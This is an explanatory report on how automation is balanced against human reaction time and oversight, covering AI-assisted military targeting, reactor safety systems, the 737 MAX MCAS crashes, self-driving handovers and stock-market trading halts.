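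The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. SpaceNews reported that the panel also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that from other sensors. The army ordered a review of human performance and reportedly sped up work on a system for tracking friendly forces. None of these problems was new. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley, who has worked on Patriot for decades, thinks the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

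### Lavender and the 20-second check

Attackers often have more control over timing than defenders do. But if they want to hit more targets in a day without adding staff, each target gets less attention.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and another armed group in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was to confirm that the person was a man. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the magazine described these officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system that erred up to 10 per cent of the time.

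The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it complied with international law.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour. With an error rate of 10 per cent, 18 of them would be mistakes. Checking that the target is male would catch the few who are women or girls, but not the men whom the system had confused with militants.

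Analysts can use a database as a list of people to attack, so the military's description of Lavender as a database does not settle the dispute. To settle it, outsiders would need to know how long analysts spent on each name and what evidence they examined, which time-stamped records could show. Without those records, outsiders have only the conflicting accounts of the officers and the military.

### A thousand targets in a day

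The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

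86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = about 86 seconds per target

Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people can check targets at once and planners can prepare some of them long before a war. But if each of the 1,000 targets needed two hours of checking on the day, the work would take 2,000 hours. That would require about 83 reviewers working at all times, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

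The work is much easier when it is spread over the weeks before a war. Ten people working 40 hours a week could do the same 2,000 hours in five weeks, while one person would need 50. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had employed ten people to reduce harm to civilians, but cuts left it with one. These staffing figures come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. A team of ten would not have checked every target alone, but the comparison suggests that the United States could have carefully checked buildings already on its lists.

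### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports give somewhat different figures.

The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. Its preliminary assessment found that an American missile was to blame, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes delays to a related intelligence review, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

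The best-supported explanation is an old database error. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military.

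AI's role is much less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and that some at Central Command had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. If so, they relied on a check that the software did not perform. But the public evidence does not show whether Maven recommended the school, or whether anyone approved the strike because of it. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan's headline goes further than the story, in which investigators blame old intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

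Haste probably made the error harder to catch. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. But the school had been recognisable as one for years, and planners had a long time to correct the database, most of it before the war began. Slowing the first day's strikes would have helped only if somebody had used the time to look at a recent image or find the 2019 correction.

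Evidence from earlier military uses of AI does not settle whether it makes such errors more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI, with no evidence that AI reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

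Also during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst at Special Operations Command had written with an AI chatbot. CNN revealed the incident in September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI write this up as an ordinary intelligence report, which then went out to other parts of the military.

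Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence, when armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that claim is hard to judge because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN also did not give the ship's destination, and Central Command had not immediately commented.

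Keating sees the incident as a clear example of automation bias. That may fit the analyst, but the officers who later received the document saw it in the usual format and may not have known that a chatbot had produced its central claim. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the sources.

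Officials could probably have caught the error earlier. Cargo ships take days or weeks to reach port, so there is usually time to check a claim before sending aircraft. Officials also still had time to stop, because they can call off a boarding until somebody boards the ship. A label on the report saying that an AI had identified the cargo, with links to the original intelligence, might have prompted the same check before anyone took off.

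### The case for speed

The argument for automating defence against incoming missiles is very strong, because a person who needs two minutes to approve an intercept cannot stop a missile that arrives in 90 seconds. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot apparently stopped nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, and that the Defense Science Board judged its performance a substantial success despite the friendly fire deaths.

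Speed can also protect troops during an attack. Soldiers under rocket fire need somebody to find the launcher before its crew fires again or drives away. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Even a fixed building may be an urgent target in an opening attack, because the enemy could move the weapons or command staff inside it. But someone could usually have checked the building the week before.

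AI could also free time for people to check its work. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* repeats a claim that Maven makes targeting decisions ten times faster without sacrificing analytical judgement. At that rate, a target that once took four hours to prepare would take 24 minutes. A commander who kept the number of targets the same could use the 3 hours and 36 minutes saved on each one to check it, but ordering ten times as many targets would use up all the time saved.

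The first day in Iran suggests that the United States used much of the gain to strike more targets. Newsweek reported that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. Feldstein argues that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If targets were running out, planners could have spent longer on many of them without leaving aircraft idle, although in February they may not have known that the list would run short.

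### Rules for checking targets and sharing authority

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The government deliberately kept this standard flexible, which makes sense for a rule that covers both a ship defending itself and a drone hunting for targets. But it does not specify how much checking by a commander is enough. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not amount to control if AI leaves people too little time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

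*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes that a person verify every lethal action, especially where civilians are likely to die, and that independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. A rushed officer could satisfy the first requirement by pressing a button. The requirement would be stronger if it specified what evidence the person must check. For example, it could prohibit any planned strike on a building until somebody had compared the building's database entry with a recent image. This rule might well have protected the school in Minab, and it would not affect defence against missiles.

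Since the Minab strike, the military has made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir's help. Yeshiva World News' *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports that the system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. Analysts also use more public information, and planners follow stricter procedures for updating old targets. These changes address the right problem, but Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence databases itself. Staff may also trust its warnings so much that they stop looking for errors it has missed, as some reportedly did before the strike.

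Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Hudson wants a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete halt during a war could endanger troops who depend on air support. A narrower pause could stop only planned strikes on buildings until staff had rechecked the entries, and commanders could still defend their forces.

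Allies face a further difficulty when they connect weapons and sensors but have different rules for using them. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, notes that Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control, while American policy permits them subject to human judgement. Oktenli proposes that each country declare in advance, in machine-readable form, when a system may use force. A shared system would apply the strictest of these limits and record which one it used, and allies would practise resolving disagreements in exercises.

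This would settle the question of authority before a crisis, when people have time to argue about it. But the strictest limit can be dangerous. If one country requires a person to approve every launch and a missile is 30 seconds away, the shared system may fail to protect anyone. Allies could avoid this by declaring one limit for shooting down missiles and a stricter one for attacking people or buildings.

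## Reactors and aircraft: designing for human reaction time

Designers of reactors and aircraft can decide how long the machine must stay safe before it needs a person to act, whereas a warship's crew cannot choose how fast a missile approaches. Britain's nuclear regulator expects reactors to stay safe for about 30 minutes without human action. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would correct a fault in one control system within about four seconds, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

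### How a reactor shuts itself down

Some reactor faults develop too fast for anyone to respond, so a protection system stops the reactor automatically. Sensors measure conditions such as reactor power, cooling-water pressure and water level. If a measurement passes a preset limit, control rods drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. Engineers call this shutdown a trip or a scram.

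The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* divides one common design of reactor protection system into instruments, logic, circuit breakers and rods, which are grouped into 40 to 60 clusters. Electric current holds the rods above the core. To trip the reactor, the logic opens the breakers, which cuts the current, and the rods fall under their own weight. A power failure also makes the rods fall, which meets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requirement that the system fail to a safe condition when it loses power.

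A single sensor would be too unreliable to control automatic shutdown, since it could trip a reactor that is running normally or miss a real emergency. NRC documents describe two to four physically and electrically separate instruments for each protective function. These feed two sets of logic, and either set can trip the reactor once enough instruments show an unsafe reading.

The voting rule determines which mistakes are more likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose that sensors fail independently and that each has a 1 per cent chance of signalling a false emergency and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real one.

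| Sensors needed for a trip | False shutdown | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

A second sensor makes missed emergencies much rarer but almost doubles the false shutdowns. With three sensors, two of which must agree to trigger a shutdown, both mistakes become rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another arrangement, in which four water-level sensors form two pairs and a shutdown requires a signal from each pair. With the same invented figures, this arrangement would cause a false shutdown 0.04 per cent of the time and miss 0.02 per cent of emergencies.

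The fourth sensor is most useful during maintenance. The NRC explains that to test one of three sensors, staff set it to signal a trip, so a signal from either of the other two can shut the plant down. With four sensors, they can bypass the one being tested and still have a two-of-three system. But as with missile warnings, extra sensors help little if one mistake affects them all.

Automatic shutdown is easier to justify than automatic missile launch because a false alarm mainly means the owner loses some electricity output. Shutdown doesn't end the emergency, though, because radioactive material in the core still produces heat, at about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown and around 1 per cent several hours later. Unless water carries this heat away, the fuel can melt.

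### Thirty minutes without the operators

In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that a plant's safety systems should start automatically if a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes. The plant should then need no human action for about half an hour. Designers therefore have to provide enough cooling water to last that long, as well as the equipment that turns it on.

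The 30-minute rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. The figure does not come from timing operators, and ONR says that any measured time would vary by fault and by plant.

Suppose operators need 12 minutes after an alarm to diagnose a fault and plan a response, then 10 minutes to start a pump by hand. The owner must assume they start work on the pump no earlier than minute 30, so the plant must stay safe without it until at least minute 40. The 18 minutes between the end of planning and minute 30 are a margin for error. If diagnosis and planning took 45 minutes instead, the plant would have to stay safe without the pump until at least minute 55.

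Western European regulators also use 30 minutes, but they count from the start of the fault, while Britain's ONR counts from the moment the operators receive a warning. If the instruments took five minutes to reveal a fault, the plant would have to stay safe without operator action until minute 35 under the British rule, but only until minute 30 under the European one. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant.

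The rule allows exceptions. Owners of existing plants may rely on faster action if they can show that operators will manage it and that automation is not reasonably practicable. ONR also accepts that a crane driver can respond sooner, because the driver is already paying attention and the right action is always to stop the crane.

Some newer designs extend the period to 72 hours. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool the core for three days after an accident without operator action, outside electricity or diesel generators. Gravity and natural circulation move the water, and after three days staff have to refill a tank on top of the building. Such designs still need automatic shutdown, and an NRC list for a passive plant includes a reactor trip whenever the passive heat-removal system starts. Three days is long enough to bring in fresh staff and equipment, but the figure applies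 only to accidents the designers planned for. Some valves must also still open at the start.

### Three Mile Island: time without the right information

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of one of the plant's two reactors. The reactor shut down automatically in about one second, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. A relief valve opened, as it should have, to reduce the pressure in the cooling system, but then stuck open.

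The valve times and the coolant loss in the table come from *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert. The pump times come from the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The reactor shuts down and the relief valve opens |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but does not |
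| About 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators sharply reduce the emergency flow |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators switch off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 100 minutes | The system has lost over a third of its coolant |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Staff finally stop the leak with a backup valve |

The operators believed the relief valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. But the light went out when the electric power that opened the valve was cut, whether or not the valve had closed. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* adds that the control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. Operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls pressure. That level was high, so they assumed water covered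 the core.

The emergency pumps were now likely to fill the pressuriser completely, which would have made the pressure hard to control. The operators had learned in training to avoid this, so they cut the flow to a reactor that was already losing water. The core overheated and partly melted. The radioactive release was small, and the NRC says it had no detectable effects on health.

The core stayed under water for roughly an hour and a half, three times the period in the British rule, so lack of time was not the main problem. Three Mile Island Alert argues that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had closed the backup valve early or left the emergency pumps running. The operators made the most damaging decision within five minutes, when they knew least about the fault.

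Requiring operators to wait could therefore have helped more than giving them extra time. Under the current ONR guidance, nobody should be able to turn down a working safety system during the first 30 minutes while the protection signal requiring it is still active. Locking operators out completely would also be dangerous because safety systems can fail, so the guidance lets them start a system early or step in when one is not working properly. To do this well, they need instruments that show whether each system is working.

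After the accident, American plants added indicators of the actual position of relief valves, displays showing how close the coolant was to boiling, and ways to monitor the water in the reactor vessel. The NRC also describes a complete overhaul of operator training and staffing. Simulator practice became more important, and operators received new emergency procedures for responding to symptoms such as falling pressure, so they could protect the core before they had identified the cause.

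### MCAS and the two 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board explains how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

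Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could set it off repeatedly.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and heights. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

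Another crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain turned off electric power to the stabiliser, and the crew landed safely using manual controls. Pilots could therefore survive the fault if they recognised what was happening, but this crew had not done so at the first activation either.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to the NTSB, the crew discussed the cutoff switches after the second MCAS activation and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns. The flight data suggest that electric power to the stabiliser was back on 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then activated once more, and the aircraft dived.

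### Where the four seconds came from

Test-flight guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, often allows pilots one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, traces how this guidance became a design assumption. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded within those four seconds would have little movement to correct.

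0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

The first activation in each accident lasted nine or ten seconds and moved the stabiliser about two and a half degrees. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to counter the movement roughly 12 seconds after it started, about three seconds after it ended. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* reports that a key assessment of pilots' reactions also used a slower rate of 0.20 degrees per second. At that rate, the stabiliser would move only 0.8 degrees in four seconds.

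The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. It traced the three-second figure back decades, citing a 1968 document from a time when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. The guidance was also meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond, while airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect a fault. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the time assumed in the guidance, even when they expected the event.

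Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds might be too short. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how two Boeing pilots tried to handle a runaway stabiliser in a simulator in 2012. One responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, because the crew could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough.

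The ten-second result does not fully explain the accidents. The simulated fault occurred during a tightening turn, and both airliners stayed in the air for minutes after MCAS first activated. Repeated activations and confusing alarms probably mattered more than one slow response. But the test should have made Boeing doubt the four-second figure, because even a test pilot took more than twice as long.

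### How the assumption passed certification

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB explains that this rating assumed pilots would respond in time and determined which safety requirements the system had to meet. US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would probably have forced Boeing to use more than one sensor instead of relying on pilots to respond quickly.

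Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the test left out much of what made the real emergency confusing. It moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the shaking column or the warnings about speed and height. The FAA's guidance did not expose this weakness because, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

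In six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, Boeing noted that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer said he did not know about the ten-second result when he approved MCAS. These findings come from the committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote in often harsh language, but they rest on Boeing's documents and its employees' testimony.

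Boeing argued in its defence that pilots already knew how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. After the first accident, a company official told American Airlines pilots that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". The previous Lion Air crew had used the standard procedure successfully. But Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. It made little sense to treat pilots as part of the safety design when most did not know that the system existed and had not been told what to watch for.

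Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a faulty sensor to the flight manual, including a warning to leave the stabiliser's electric power off. That was a reasonable temporary measure, but it still relied on the crew to find the right procedure while several alarms were going off. At a meeting in late November, a Boeing official predicted a software fix in about six weeks. The second aircraft crashed 15 weeks after that meeting, before Boeing had delivered the fix.

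### Making pilots' reaction time matter less

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. The board wanted manufacturers' estimates of how pilots would respond to a fault to account for every alarm the fault could trigger. It also asked for tested methods of checking these estimates, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A 2020 US law requires the FAA to check that manufacturers use realistic response times.

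Choosing the right pilots for the tests is also difficult. After the accidents, GAMA (2023), a manufacturers' trade group, listed pilot response time and representative pilots among 12 topics for improvement. Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) gives guidance on choosing pilots. Ordinary airline pilots are a better guide to normal reactions than a company's test pilots, but even they may respond faster in a simulator, where they expect something to go wrong.

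Boeing's redesign made a slow pilot response much less dangerous, so the aircraft depends less on any such estimate. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser among the safety issues. The new software compares two sensors and shuts MCAS off if their readings differ too much. It also allows only one activation per event, which pilots can always overcome by pulling on the control column.

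A reactor's safety systems keep cooling it for at least 30 minutes without human action, so operators have time to understand a fault before they act. The original MCAS software on the 737 MAX relied on pilots as the last resort. When a bad sensor reading made the software push the nose down, only the pilots could stop it, and if they didn't respond, the nose could keep going down. Designers can distinguish the two arrangements by working out what happens if nobody responds.

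### Cars that hand control back

Cars that drive themselves on motorways combine both approaches. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping at up to 130 km/h, the car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop by itself. At top speed, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. If nobody responds, it turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from top speed takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But when Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over without urgency, their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers but not all, and a driver who has grabbed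 the wheel may still not understand the traffic. The automatic stop protects those who respond too late, although a car standing in a motorway lane is also a danger. Ordinary driver-assistance systems offer less protection, since the driver must watch the road constantly and may have to take over with no warning.

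## Stock markets: trading halts and automatic limits

Unlike an aircraft in flight, trading on an exchange can be stopped instantly and restarted a few minutes later. Pausing has therefore become the usual remedy when computers trade faster than people can follow. American exchanges now pause trading in individual shares and funds thousands of times a year, mostly under rules they adopted after prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in May 2010.

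### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no news could explain the fall and rebound. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the main official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. They released their findings that September.

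Markets had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. the fund company Waddell & Reed started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so selling it would protect the firm's funds if shares kept falling. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

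High-frequency traders, whose computers usually hold a position for seconds or minutes, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades all counted as volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a program with a 9 per cent target increases its sales from 1,800 to 9,000 a minute, even if there are no new buyers.

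By 2:45 there were very few buyers left. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price began rising almost as soon as trading resumed and gained more than 40 points.

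Individual shares took longer to recover because the pause did not apply to them. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. The one-cent trades were possible because some dealers kept token offers to buy at prices they never expected anyone to accept. When the real buyers withdrew, the exchanges' computers matched sellers with these offers. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades priced at least 60 per cent away from where the shares had been trading.

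### What started the crash and what ended it

Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said its contracts made up only 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market could normally absorb such trades easily. But a daily total is a poor measure of selling pressure over a few minutes. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, when buyers were already scarce.

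High-frequency traders are often blamed for the crash too. In *The Flash Crash*, an earlier paper with the same title, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) examined individual E-mini trades and found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Panic by these firms probably didn't cause the crash, but they held contracts too briefly to absorb such a large sale.

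Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Some traders buy a share or index where it is cheap and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps prices in line across exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, found evidence that this trading broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that the first stocks to show such a breakdown were also the first to crash. This fits the official account, since a large sale pushes prices down further when buyers elsewhere cannot respond.

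In 2015 the US government named another suspect in the 2010 flash crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats.

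Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His sell orders were far from the current price, and they found that imbalances among such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. They think the unsettled market and the Waddell & Reed order are enough to explain the crash. They cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to Sarao's orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

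Researchers also disagree about whether the five-second pause ended the crash. The official account and Kirilenko and colleagues credit it with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues point instead to the labelling of late trade reports, which began at almost the same time. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices mixed with current ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the reports to catch up.

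The pause is still the simpler explanation, but one event is not enough to prove it. Five seconds was too short for people to work out what was wrong, so if the pause helped, it did so by interrupting the chain of sales long enough for new buy orders to arrive.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

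Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The code had to be installed on eight servers, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company had moved the counter that showed when Power Peg had filled an order, without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

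When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept trading even after filling them. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening 89 minutes later, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An hour and a half would probably have been enough to compare the eight servers, but nobody noticed that there was a problem.

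Senior staff saw a huge position building up when trading began, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because it was collecting in an account that also held leftover trades from other sources. The screen they used to monitor risk did not show the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

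$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million per minute

This is only an average, because the final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it later unwound its positions, but it gives an idea of how expensive each attempt at diagnosis was. Disconnecting the servers would have interrupted about 1 per cent of US share trading, and customers could have sent their orders through other brokers.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or about $148 million per minute of trading. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Enforcing such a low limit might have interfered with normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds.

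An SEC rule already required brokers to have such automatic limits. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight, in the first case under that rule. Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

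### Three layers of protection

Knight's mistake would not have triggered a halt based on a market index, because the firm was buying some stocks while selling others. The United States therefore uses separate safeguards for the whole market, single stocks and individual brokers.

| Safeguard | Trigger | What happens | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later | Exchanges, with SEC approval |
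| Market closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day | Exchanges, with SEC approval |
| Price band | A stock's best buy or sell offer stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes | Exchanges, with SEC approval |
| Pre-trade limit | An order breaks a limit on price, size or the firm's total risk | The broker's computer rejects it | The broker, under SEC rules |
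| Kill switch | A person or a preset limit activates it | The system cancels open orders and blocks new ones | The broker or the exchange |

Market-wide trading halts followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 per cent in a day. According to IEX, an American exchange, the industry introduced them in 1988 to give traders more time to assess information. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the Flash Crash that year fell just short of it. Regulators approved the present, lower thresholds in 2012. Stock-index futures have matching limits, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a law firm's briefing, so selling cannot simply continue there when share trading stops.

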